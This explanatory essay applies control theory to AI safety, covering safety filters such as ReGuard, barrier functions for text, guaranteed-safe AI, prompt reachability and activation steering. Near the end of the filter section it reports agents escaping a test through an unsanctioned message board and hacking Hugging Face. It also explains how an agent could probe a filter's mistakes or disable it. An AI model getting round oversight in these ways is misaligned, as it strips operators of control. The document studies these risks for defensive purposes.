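Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. *Limits to Control*, which describes the research programme built around such arguments, therefore takes "long term" to mean hundreds of years in practice. It sets a minimal standard for safety: conditions must remain within the range people need to survive. The programme aims to prove that even this standard is impossible to meet.

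Ellen's account of the loop is sound, and the invented model shows how an error can grow while a correction is delayed. But showing that control is incomplete isn't enough to establish his conclusion, because every controller is incomplete. The heater doesn't respond to nearly everything in the room, including the position of every air molecule, and still holds the temperature. An AI wouldn't have to trace each side effect to its source if it could measure the conditions people need and restore them when they changed. Ellen anticipates this objection and accepts that temperature and pressure are easy to measure and control locally, but he says that countless other conditions also matter. His worry is reasonable, since a list of everything people need may be incomplete, as it was in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. But as he recognises, the question is whether the control available exceeds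 the control required. He gives no estimate of either, so his argument can't settle the question.

Tamsin Leake, who works on AI alignment, replied to Ellen that an aligned and dominant AI would notice the danger and act against it. It would ensure that conditions on Earth depended on its decisions and not on which components multiplied. It could also design a successor with such good error correction that almost no copy would ever become corrupted. Ellen answered that this assumes what he disputes. Correcting flipped bits in a memory chip is well understood, but it doesn't help detect a harmful pattern in a large network made up of those bits, and at higher levels it becomes less clear what counts as an error. Leake's reply does show that selection does not always overcome deliberate control, but neither of them shows which would be stronger in this case.

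In another discussion of the argument, a critic observed that people run many complex systems in which errors stay limited instead of accumulating. A defender cited Boeing, where a panel came off an aircraft in flight even though two earlier crashes of the 737 Max had given the company and its regulator strong reason to tighten their procedures. The example shows that small errors can combine to get past several layers of control. But the industry could also learn from the accident, and this kind of feedback has made flying safer.

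*Designing for perpetual control* compares keeping a changing AI system on course to building a perpetual motion machine, because an AI that keeps learning keeps changing, only a small fraction of the possible changes are safe, and given enough time it will make an unsafe one. The analogy is misleading in one respect. A perpetual motion machine is impossible because it has to run without outside energy, whereas a control loop continually takes in energy and information. A refrigerator, for example, stays cold as long as someone supplies it with electricity and repairs.

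The argument about time is stronger, but it depends on how the risk changes. If every round of self-improvement has a 1% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63% after 100 rounds and approaches certainty as the rounds continue. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each round, the total never exceeds 2%. Yudkowsky once set a standard that also considers total risk, which Yampolskiy quotes. He said that one way to prove control impossible would be to show that no AI can modify itself over many rounds while keeping its aims knowably stable and the total probability of failure low. Optimists need a reason to expect the risk to keep falling, such as more capable AI systems being better at checking their successors. Pessimists expect checking to become harder as the systems become more complicated.

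A reader of the perpetual motion post argued that humanity is also a learning machine that keeps changing itself, so the same logic applies to people without AI. The reader thought people could not control far more intelligent systems for long, and that the more serious question was whether such systems could control themselves. In the reader's view, these systems would have more power to destroy everything around them and more ability to prevent that destruction. The reader considered the risks high whichever route people took.

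## Can a safety filter keep an AI agent out of harmful states?

A controller that minimises a total cost may risk a crash if doing so lowers the total. Suppose a delivery van's cost function assigns a penalty of 1 to each minute of delay and 1,000 to a collision. An optimal controller will accept a 1% chance of a collision to save eleven minutes. A higher collision penalty makes it more cautious, but a long enough delay will still justify the risk. A constraint forbids the trade altogether. Designers who use constraints have to list the outcomes they can't accept. This is usually quicker than describing everything they want, but leaving an outcome off the list can do as much harm as leaving something out of a proxy objective.

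### How far ahead a filter has to look

A car travelling at 20 m/s with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s² needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2\times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. If there is no room to swerve, the driver can avoid an obstacle 50 metres ahead but not one 35 metres ahead. At 35 metres, the car will hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s even if the driver brakes at once. The car hasn't touched anything yet, so a check for collisions would find nothing wrong, but it is already too late.

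Control engineers use four definitions to make this exact:

- The *failure set* $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states that must never occur, here those in which the car has run into the obstacle.
- The *margin function* $\ell(z)$ measures how far a state $z$ is from failure, and is negative inside the failure set. Here it is the gap $d$ in metres.
- The *safety value function* is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller does its best to stay away from failure:

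$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(z_t).$$

- The *safe set* contains every state with $V(z) \ge 0$.

For the car, $V = d - v^2/10$. An obstacle at 50 metres gives a value of 10, and an obstacle at 35 metres gives −5, although the margin is large in both cases. The value function satisfies a version of the Bellman equation with a minimum in place of a sum:

$$V(z) = \max_a \min\{\ell(z),\, V(z')\},$$

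where $z'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. In a sum, a good hour can make up for a bad one. In a minimum, only the worst moment counts.

A *safety filter* checks each action an agent proposes. It has three parts, all derived from $V$. The *fallback policy* takes the actions that keep $V$ as high as possible, which here means full braking. The *monitor* calculates what $V$ would be after the proposed action. The *intervention rule* allows the action if that value is positive and otherwise replaces it with the fallback.

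Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the obstacle, and the filter checks a new action every 0.4 seconds. If the driver tries to accelerate at 3 m/s², the car would end up 41.8 metres away and need 44.9 metres to stop, so the filter brakes instead. If the driver holds 20 m/s, the car would have 42 metres left and need 40 to stop, so the filter allows it. At the next check, holding the speed would leave only 34 metres, so the filter brakes and the car stops 2 metres short of the obstacle. A monitor that checked only for a collision before the next step would not brake until the car was within 8 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 18 m/s or more.

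The fallback doesn't have to be the best one available. If it slowed the car by only 2.5 m/s², the filter could still prevent a crash, but it would have to intervene 80 metres before the obstacle. Overestimating what the fallback can do is more dangerous than using a weak one. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the filter in the example would still intervene only 42 metres before the obstacle, and the car would hit it at 8 m/s. Robust control would base the intervention distance on the worst grip in a stated range.

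### The user as an opponent

Obstacles stay where they are, but people react to what an AI does. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore model the interaction as a dynamic game between the AI and an imaginary adversary who chooses the person's behaviour:

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi_{\text{AI}}}\, \min_{\pi_{\text{H}}}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(z_t).$$

Here $z$ is the AI's internal representation, such as an encoding of the conversation so far. The person's needs determine the failure set. As long as $V$ stays positive, the AI can pursue its ordinary objective, which reflects the person's values.

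The adversary may choose only actions that the designers consider possible, so the safe set depends heavily on what they include. Suppose the car is 30 metres behind another and both are travelling at 20 m/s. If the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s² at most, it travels 25 metres while stopping. A gap of 15 metres is then enough, and the car behind is safe. If the adversary can also make the car ahead stop instantly, as in a pile-up, the gap has to be 40 metres, and the car behind is outside the safe set.

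Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that a language model could generate the range of possible human replies in a conversation. They would also let designers exclude reckless behaviour, such as a person knowingly doing something harmful. This makes the game easier for the AI but excludes some of the cases that matter most. One of their examples of harm is a chatbot whose replies fuelled a user's thoughts of suicide or self-injury.

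They prove that if the interaction starts in a state from which the fallback works, and the monitor predicts correctly, the filtered AI never enters the failure set. This holds whatever the AI's task policy proposes and whatever the person does within the allowed range. But the theorem covers only failure as the AI perceives it. If a chatbot makes a racist remark and doesn't detect that it has hurt the user, the theorem's conclusion can still be true.

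### A guardrail trained on consequences

Most guardrails for language models classify text and block whatever looks dangerous. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that blocking isn't always safe, since an agent that refuses to steer a moving car can cause an accident. They built a filter called ReGuard that also finds a safer action.

In their model, the world has a true state $s$, such as a car's position or the total in a shopping cart. The agent sees only a text description of this state. Its latent state $z$ encodes as many recent observations and actions as fit in its context window. The agent responds with text, which a program or a person turns into a physical action. Pandya and colleagues define failure by the state of the world rather than the text, so the margin might be the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget.

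A value function for such an agent is too complicated to calculate exactly, so they train a network to estimate it. The undiscounted equation for $V$ has false solutions. For example, a value of −1,000 in every state satisfies it if no margin is lower than that. They therefore use a discounted version, where $Q(z,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $z$:

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s'),\; \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Big\}.$$

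With $\gamma$ below 1, repeated updates bring any two guesses closer together, so the equation has one solution and standard reinforcement learning can approximate it. But discounting can also make a state look safe when failure is unavoidable. If the margin stays at 1 until the failure takes it to −1, then with Pandya and colleagues' $\gamma$ of 0.99 the value is positive whenever the failure is 70 or more steps away. This hardly matters on a short test track, but it would matter for an agent whose mistakes take months to show.

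ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, that Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned in a simulator. A language model gives every possible next token a score and normally favours high-scoring tokens. In ReGuard, the scores are estimates of $Q$. The highest-scoring token is the fallback, and the sign of a score shows whether the action is safe. During training, the model produces an answer, the simulator returns the new margin, and an algorithm called double deep Q-learning moves the score towards the right-hand side of the equation. The discount applies only when an answer is complete, because the world doesn't change between tokens.

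Training on safety alone can turn a language model's output into gibberish. Developers usually prevent this with a KL penalty, but here the penalty would shift the scores and make the boundary between safe and unsafe less clear. Pandya and colleagues instead let the model choose only from the most likely tokens, which together make up 90% of the original model's probability. When the model has to write whole sentences, they also blend the trained model's scores with the original model's. Training for the driving task took 66 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

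In the driving task, the agent steers a car past two obstacles by choosing left, straight or right. The car's speed is fixed, so it can't stop. The agent succeeds if it reaches the end of the track without hitting anything or leaving the road. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a "privileged" guardrail that reads the car's exact state, and with general language models that had no special training for the task. They also trained two "myopic" guardrails, each on a different judge's verdicts about single actions. One judge had access to the privileged guardrail's answers, and the other was a language model that judged actions without them.

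| Guardrail, steering throughout | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Myopic, judge with privileged answers | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Myopic, judge using its own judgement | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B | 22–23% | 70–77% |

Using only a text description, ReGuard came fairly close to the privileged guardrail's performance. The myopic results show how much depends on the judge, since the same kind of training succeeded about twice as often with the right answers. The comparison with GPT-5 is little evidence of what today's strongest models, or even GPT-5 with more time to reason, could do.

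ReGuard was better at driving the car than at detecting unsafe actions. It approved 99% of the actions from which its fallback could recover, but it flagged only 56% of those from which the fallback could not. The other 44% led to failures that ReGuard had predicted its fallback could avoid. GPT-5 flagged 92% of the unsafe actions, but it also rejected 94% of the actions after which the best fallback would have kept the car safe.

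Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter, intervening only when its monitor predicted failure. The same one-billion-parameter guardrail protected three Llama models of increasing size, and it gave each a higher success rate than the alternatives. For one alternative, they retrained LlamaGuard, a widely used text classifier, to predict whether the next step would cause a crash. This version had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, an option a real moving car doesn't have. Adding a myopic recovery policy helped little, because the warning often came too late for any recovery.

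**Shopping.** The agent has to get an overfull cart below $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The Llama models without such training succeeded with four or five. One of them removed small items first and ran out of time with the expensive ones still in the cart. ReGuard's lead over the best of these Llama models was only two carts out of eight.

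In the last experiment, a language model played a human driver and the guardrail could only write advice. Pandya and colleagues gave the guardrail the correct steering action, so the experiment tested whether it could persuade the driver to take it. When the guardrail intervened as a filter, successful trips rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a second driver, who listened only to advice that sounded urgent, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The filter intervened often, in 62% of time steps with the first driver and 72% with the second.

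With the reluctant driver, ReGuard's advice stressed the danger and put the recommended action in capital letters. That is reasonable when a crash is imminent, but a guardrail that learns only from outcomes could also learn to frighten people when there is little danger, unless its designers count that as a failure too. Bajcsy and Fisac similarly warn that someone could use models of the feedback between people and AI to manipulate users.

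### What a learned value function guarantees

The theorem about safety filters assumes a monitor that is always right, but a trained network only estimates the value function. Pandya and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee. They suggest using techniques such as conformal prediction, which uses results from a set of trials to put a statistical bound on a network's errors in new cases that resemble those trials.

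A safety filter with a perfect test record can still fail many times in use. If a filter passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. In a service with a million conversations a day, that allows up to about 3,000 failures a day. Bajcsy and Fisac expect that AI developers will have to settle for statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. They accept that these are weaker than the guarantees engineers seek elsewhere, under which a catastrophe can happen only if a stated assumption is false.

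Averaging in the equations can also hide risk. Pandya and colleagues' undiscounted equation uses the expected value of the next state. If an action is equally likely to lead to a value of 10 or −2, the average is 4, so the filter would allow it even though it leads to failure half the time. A worst-case version would block that action, along with any other that had even a tiny chance of disaster. Designers who want something in between must decide how much risk to accept, which brings back some of the trade-offs that constraints were meant to eliminate.

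### Barrier functions for text

A *control barrier function* avoids some of the work of calculating $V$. The designer picks a function $h$ that is positive in acceptable states and negative elsewhere, and allows only actions that don't reduce it too fast. In discrete time the rule is

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge \gamma\, h(x_k), \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1,$$

where $\gamma$ is now a measure of strictness and not a discount factor. If $h$ starts at 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, it can't fall below 0.4 at the next step or 0.2 at the one after. It can approach zero but never cross it, provided that some permitted action is always available.

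*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applies this rule to text. The state $x_k$ is the text so far, and each new token is an action. The function $h$ comes from a classifier that scores how positive the text sounds. The filter sets the probability of every token that breaks the rule to zero and scales up the rest. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first breaks the rule, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4. A longer version, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025), proves that this is the smallest change that satisfies the rule, measured by KL divergence.

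With $\gamma = 0$, the filter is a plain blocklist that rejects a token only if it makes the text unacceptable. A higher $\gamma$ keeps the text away from the boundary, which might mean fewer rejections later. In the 2024 experiment, the blocklist rejected an average of 210 tokens per text, compared with 138 at $\gamma = 0.2$ and 162 at $\gamma = 0.7$. The 2025 experiment, which used 50 openings from Reddit, showed no steady pattern. The blocklist rejected 368, while the filters with $\gamma$ between 0.2 and 0.8 rejected from 299 to 575.

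At $\gamma = 1$, the filter rejected any token that made its classifier rate the text as less positive. Another language model rated the texts 0.66 for positivity, compared with 0.24 without a filter and 0.35 to 0.39 with the milder filters. But the filter rejected about 10,500 tokens per text, and one text ended in a string of hashtags such as "#lovely" and "#fun", which satisfied the classifier but made the text worse.

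Checking one token at a time can also block harmless text. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example of a sentence that starts by calling someone clumsy and then praises their ambition. They therefore extended the filter to check several tokens together. With three tokens at a time and two candidates to choose from, all of the filtered texts were positive, while 30% of the texts from a method that picks the better-scoring candidate were not. With five candidates, both methods produced only positive texts.

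Other researchers apply barrier functions inside the model. *BarrierSteer* (2026) treats the network's hidden states as the state of the system being controlled and uses learned safety classifiers to steer them away from unsafe regions. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that, in a continuous-time model of a language model, controlling only the first token is enough to make any function that meets mild conditions a barrier function. According to *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), the result covers toxicity classifiers for almost every choice of the model's weights.

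This shows that the control is powerful, not that it prevents harm. If almost any function can serve as a barrier, a bad toxicity classifier can too. A filter that keeps text positive would pass a cheerful message urging someone to put all their savings into one share. *RBCBF* reports a further problem, that local safety signals give only weak guidance for repairing text when an adversarial prompt keeps pushing the model towards unsafe answers. Its method treats a violation as risk that builds up over the text, and goes back to an earlier point to correct it.

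### Proofs in place of estimates

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a higher standard than a filter that usually works. A guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three things:

- a *world model*, which describes how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states what the AI must not bring about;
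- a *verifier*, which shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, for example with a formal proof.

For the car, the world model could include the assumption that the brakes always provide a deceleration of at least 4 m/s², and the specification could forbid collisions. A verifier could then prove that the car never hits a stationary obstacle if the filter always leaves at least $v^2/8$ metres to stop. This proof would cover every speed and distance, which no number of test drives could do. The world model should include every future effect that bears on the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Its assumptions should be cautious where possible.

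The proof is only as reliable as the model it uses. A model of braking, for example, may be accurate on average but wrong about ice. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, finds that even accurate predictions aren't enough to establish safety. Errors can also enter when the system observes, remembers, evaluates plans or carries out actions, and they can persist when it learns from its own results.

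The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is probably the Safeguarded AI programme, formerly led by David Dalrymple, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million and calls quantitative safety guarantees a neglected area of research. One part of the programme builds a common language and platform for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs. Another part was to develop the machine learning needed to use these tools. ARIA sought a single team to lead the second phase of that part, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

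ARIA stopped that competition shortly before applications closed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen no team, because he now expected ordinary progress in frontier models to supply many of the abilities the programme needed. In January 2026 he told the Guardian that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable probably won't arrive in time, given the economic pressure (reported in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*). He thought controlling and limiting the damage might still be possible.

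The programme has since moved towards practical uses under a new director, Nora Ammann, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code that runs on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. A further round of applications is open until 31 October 2026.

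The method suits software unusually well because engineers can specify exactly that a program must never read memory outside its allotted space, and the rules of the programming language provide most of the world model. Success with software would make it harder for an AI agent to break out of its container, but people would still not know how to write a specification for good financial advice.

### Who decides what counts as failure?

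Bajcsy and Fisac describe four ways for an AI to learn what people need. Designers can write rules that apply to everyone. The AI can draw on common sense, for instance that nobody wants an electric shock. Users can state their own needs, such as avoiding a food they are allergic to. The AI can also infer unstated needs from someone's behaviour, such as the need to avoid a topic that upsets them because of a past trauma.

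As a small test of common sense, Bajcsy and Fisac showed GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot helps a child make popcorn in a bowl covered with a plate, and asked whether the user might have come to harm. GPT-4's answer listed three possible hazards: the bowl might not be microwave-safe, steam could build up under the plate, and four minutes might be too long. This is encouraging, but they call such evidence anecdotal. Recognising a hazard when asked about it is also easier than noticing it unprompted among thousands of ordinary conversations.

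A longer list of failures isn't always safer, because it can leave a filter with no safe action to offer. If an investment assistant's failure set contains only ruin, it can buy shares with some of a client's savings. If the set contains any loss, the assistant can't buy shares, and if it also contains losing value to inflation, the assistant may not be able to hold cash either. The safe set can then be empty. People will disagree about what counts as a failure, and the users who bear the losses may not be the ones who decide. ReGuard avoids the problem only because its specification is fixed before training. Pandya and colleagues leave it to future work to let different people set different limits on the same guardrail.

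### Can a filter hold against an agent more capable than itself?

In principle, a safety filter can work however capable the agent is. The theorem covers any task policy, including a brilliant and hostile one, because the filter only needs a correct prediction of whether the fallback will still work after the next action, not a model of the agent's plan. Similarly, a simple brake that acts directly on the wheels can stop a car however skilled its driver is. Pandya and colleagues' experiment, in which a small guardrail protected larger models, is consistent with this, but those models had only three actions to choose from and weren't trying to get past the guardrail.

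An agent that tries to get past the filter can search for its mistakes. Suppose the filter wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand, and its errors are independent. If the agent thinks of 5,000 harmful plans, there is a better than 99% chance that at least one would pass. If it has to submit them one by one, the filter will reject about a thousand on average before passing one, and the operators can shut the agent down long before that. But if the agent can predict the filter's decisions, perhaps because it has access to a copy, it can submit only a plan that will pass.

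The agent can also act in ways that the filter's model leaves out. According to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A filter that judged each agent's messages separately might have found most of them harmless. To catch the attack in time, the filter's state would have had to include what the agents collectively knew and could do.

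Bajcsy and Fisac are optimistic only if unauthorised parties can't remove or alter the filter. Designers could add "the filter is disabled" to the failure set, so that the monitor would also block actions that lead to that state. But the monitor would have to recognise those actions, and an agent that writes software could find ways to disable the filter that the designers never considered. Bajcsy and Fisac expect filters to improve along with AI, since stronger models can predict hazards better. A filter built from the same model as the agent would improve with it, but it might also miss the same hazards or share the agent's aims.

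## Can a language model be analysed as a controlled system?

A safety filter judges what a model proposes to do. Since 2023, some researchers have applied control theory to the language model itself. They ask which outputs a suitable input can bring about, and whether feedback can hold the model's behaviour near a set-point. A language model can become a plant in two ways:

| | Control through text | Control through activations |
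|---|---|---|
| State | The text so far | The numbers that the model's layers compute and pass on, called activations |
| Input | Tokens (words or pieces of words) added to the text | A vector added to the activations |
| Time step | One token | One token or one layer |
| Output | The text the model generates | The same text, or a score for it such as toxicity |
| Who can steer | Anyone who can write a prompt | Anyone who can run the model and alter its activations |

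### Which outputs can a prompt reach?

In early 2023, a company limited public access to its chatbot after users had steered it into saying things that readers found spooky or outrageous. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) asks whether a user could steer such a bot into any state. They define a *meaning* as a set of complete sentences that a classifier treats as equivalent, so "the shop is shut" and "the store has closed" might share a meaning. They argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with very small probability, and that under further conditions it can do so almost certainly. They consider a chatbot controllable in this stronger sense if only meaningful sentences count.

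The argument depends on the definitions of "meaning" and "well-trained", and the few experiments test its assumptions, not its conclusion. It also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, given enough time and memory, and a user might never find that prompt.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, dropped the restriction to meaningful text and measured what short prompts can do. In their model, the controller either adds a token at each step or leaves the language model to generate one. If the model always picks the likeliest token, the system is deterministic. The *reachable output set* $\mathcal{R}^k(x_0)$ then contains every output that some prompt of at most $k$ tokens can produce from the starting text $x_0$. They exclude the trivial solution in which the controller writes the desired output itself. A model is *$k$-$\epsilon$ controllable* on a set of starting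 texts and target outputs if

$$\Pr\{y \notin \mathcal{R}^k(x_0)\} \le \epsilon,$$

which means that prompts of this length miss at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the targets.

They also prove a limit for self-attention, the part of the model in which tokens exchange information. The starting text pushes the output of a self-attention layer in some direction. To get the desired output, the prompt has to cancel whatever part of that push is perpendicular to it. If this part has length $\lVert Y_\perp\rVert$ for some token of the starting text, the desired output is unreachable whenever

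$$\lVert Y_\perp\rVert > k\gamma.$$

Here $\gamma$ limits how much each prompt token can contribute. It depends on the starting text, the layer's weights and the maximum size of a token's representation. If the perpendicular part has length 3 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, no prompt of fewer than six tokens can produce the desired output. The theorem only rules outputs out, so a longer prompt may fail too. It also covers only one layer, while a real model stacks many with other operations in between.

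Bhargava and colleagues searched for short prompts that, placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token come next. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b.

| Target token | Reached with a prompt of at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | Over 97% in all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens the model thought likeliest | At least 85% in all three models |
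| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46% in Falcon-7b |

Among the tokens for which the search found a prompt, the unlikely ones needed hardly longer prompts than the likely ones. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely continuations the most likely. A developer therefore can't assume that an output is unreachable just because the model almost never produces it in ordinary use. The percentages are lower bounds, since the search may have missed prompts that work.

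These experiments concern one token at a time, and controlling a long reply is harder. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 ($2^{16}$) tokens, so there are about $2^{160}$ prompts of up to ten tokens. A deterministic model gives one reply to each prompt, so these prompts can produce at most about $2^{160}$ of the $2^{320}$ possible 20-token replies. This limit is another instance of Ashby's law of requisite variety. It still leaves room for a great many harmful replies, since nearly all the possible replies are gibberish.

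Later work has found models harder to control than these early results suggest. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treat a whole conversation as the control process and estimate its reachable set by sampling. They draw prompts at random, measure something about each reply, such as its length or formality, and sort the measurements into $N$ bins. If the number of samples $m$ satisfies

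$$m \ge \max\!\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ they have seen every bin that comes up with probability $p$ or more. With ten bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 5%, 104 conversations are enough. The method needs no knowledge of how the model works. Repeating it from several starting points shows which outcomes are available from all of them. Cheng and colleagues found that current language and image models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks", and that the results vary a good deal between models and tasks.

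The two findings are compatible. Bhargava and colleagues searched for the best prompt for each passage separately, while Cheng and colleagues sampled prompts and required the same outcomes to be reachable from every starting point. A user making ordinary requests can easily miss an output that a determined attacker would find. The sampling guarantee is therefore more useful for checking whether developers' own controls work than for showing that an attacker's will fail. In the ten-bin example, covering outcomes with a probability of one in a million would take about 5.3 million conversations, and the guarantee would still apply only to prompts drawn in the same way.

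### Steering with a learned value function

*Activation steering* works inside the model. In its simplest form, developers record the model's average activations on two sets of texts, such as toxic and harmless ones, then add the difference between the averages to the activations while the model runs. They add the same amount whatever the model is writing, like a heater on a fixed setting.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, replaced the fixed push with one that depends on the state. At each token $t$ they add a vector $u_t$ to the model's hidden state $s_t$, and they choose these vectors to maximise

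$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \sum_t \lVert u_t\rVert^2.$$

$R$ is the score that a reward model gives to the finished reply, and $\lambda$ is a weight on effort, like the one that kept the heater from working too hard. To see ahead, the controller needs a value function $V$ that predicts the final score from the present state. Kong's team let the model write replies without steering, scored them, and trained a small neural network on the hidden states using the Bellman equation. While the model is writing, the controller starts from $u_t = 0$ and takes a few small steps uphill,

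$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \alpha\,\nabla V(s_t + u_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of a step. This is feedback, because each correction depends on the state the model has actually reached.

Kong and colleagues tested the method on Vicuna-7B, Falcon-7B and Llama3-8B, aiming to make replies more helpful and less harmful. They measured how often GPT-4 judged a reply better than the one people had preferred in the dataset, and report improvements of 10.2% to 24.6% over a fixed vector in four comparisons. The strongest rival method, which uses a reward model when choosing each token, was 20 times slower.

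The small steps also limit optimization pressure. The reward model is a proxy, and $V$ estimates that proxy for an unsteered model, so its predictions should become less reliable as the steering gets stronger. Training $V$ also takes a lot of data. According to *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025), Kong's team used 349,000 prompts for one of their two datasets. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) keeps the same small network but also trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

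### Proportional, integral and derivative steering

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, use the most common controller in industry, known as PID after its three terms. Here the layers of the model play the part of time. The error $e_k$ at layer $k$ is the average activation for the desired kind of text minus the average for the undesired kind, and the push is

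$$u_k = P\,e_k + I\,(e_0 + e_1 + \dots + e_{k-1}) + D\,(e_k - e_{k-1}),$$

where the gains $P$, $I$ and $D$ set the strength of the three terms:

- The *proportional* term responds to the present error, and by itself leaves a gap like the heated room's missing 2 degrees.
- The *integral* term, which adds up past errors, closes that gap. It often overshoots, because the accumulated push is still there when the error reaches zero.
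- The *derivative* term responds to how fast the error is changing, and reduces overshoot by easing off when the gap is closing quickly.

Suppose the error along some direction is 10, 8 and 5 in three successive layers, and the gains $P$, $I$ and $D$ are 1, 0.1 and 0.5. At the third layer, the proportional term contributes 5, the integral term 1.8 and the derivative term −1.5, for a total push of 5.3.

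Nguyen and colleagues show that several popular steering methods amount to proportional control, so a lasting disturbance leaves them with a lasting error. Adding an integral term can remove this error, but only in directions that steering can influence through the next layer. Their clearest demonstration uses an untrained network with 150 layers. The models in their toxicity tests have only a few dozen, so errors have fewer layers in which to accumulate and settle.

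In those tests, the models continued 1,000 prompts chosen to elicit offensive text, and a classifier counted the toxic continuations. PID steering reduced the toxic share from 4.17% to 0.51% for Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% for Llama3-8B. A constant steering vector reduced it to 1.20% and 1.82%, respectively. The best earlier method reached 0.68% on Gemma2-2B, with an error range that overlaps that of PID steering. The measured share was higher when a language model judged Gemma2-2B's continuations instead of the classifier, at 13.4% without steering and 2.9% with PID steering.

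### Is it really feedback?

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) point out in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that PID steering is open-loop once the model is in use. Developers calculate the errors beforehand from average activations and apply the resulting corrections to every prompt. This is like running a thermostat through last year's average weather, recording the heating and replaying it this year.

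Their own method, A-LQR, measures the activations while the model runs. Let $z_k$ be the activation at layer $k$ and $v_k$ the direction that separates harmless from toxic text, with length 1. The product $v_k^\top z_k$ is then a reading of how strongly the harmless feature is present, and the controller adds

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^\top z_k)\,K_k v_k,$$

where $\beta_k^*$ is the set-point. The push shrinks to nothing as the reading approaches the set-point. The gain matrix $K_k$ comes from the linear-quadratic regulator, which takes into account how a push at one layer will affect later ones.

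The regulator needs a linear model of each layer, but transformer layers aren't linear. Skifstad and colleagues argue that a given layer responds to small changes in much the same way whatever the input, so they can calculate the gains once. In Gemma-2-2B's first and last layers, these responses had a similarity of about 0.8 across unrelated inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The approximation is weaker in the middle layers, where even related prompts scored only around 0.5. Unlike the controller in Doyle's example, this one can read every activation directly, so it doesn't need a Kalman filter to estimate the state.

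Skifstad and colleagues also re-ran the earlier methods on the same kind of toxicity test. Nguyen's team had extended the Mean-AcT method with the integral and derivative terms.

| Steering | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16% | 5.14% | 3.26% |
| Fixed vector (ActAdd) | 1.10% | 0.56% | 0.16% |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50% | 0.72% | 3.64% |
| PID, calculated beforehand | 0.86% | 0.70% | 3.52% |
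| PID with live feedback | 0.80% | 0.66% | 0.60% |
| A-LQR | 0.18% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

PID steering has no consistent advantage over Mean-AcT here, and neither reduced toxicity on Qwen-2.5-14B. The version with live feedback did much better on that model, but it also used a different set-point, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. A simple fixed vector reduced toxicity there nearly as much as A-LQR, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 79% to 61%, while A-LQR left the score almost unchanged.

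Steering towards truthful answers did more damage to the model's other abilities. On questions built around common misconceptions, A-LQR raised a combined score for truth and informativeness from 55 to 85 for Qwen-2.5-32B, but the model's MMLU score fell from 83% to 75%. The regulator's cost function leaves out this damage, which is a familiar problem in control. It penalizes large pushes, but the size of a push is only a rough measure of the harm to other abilities.

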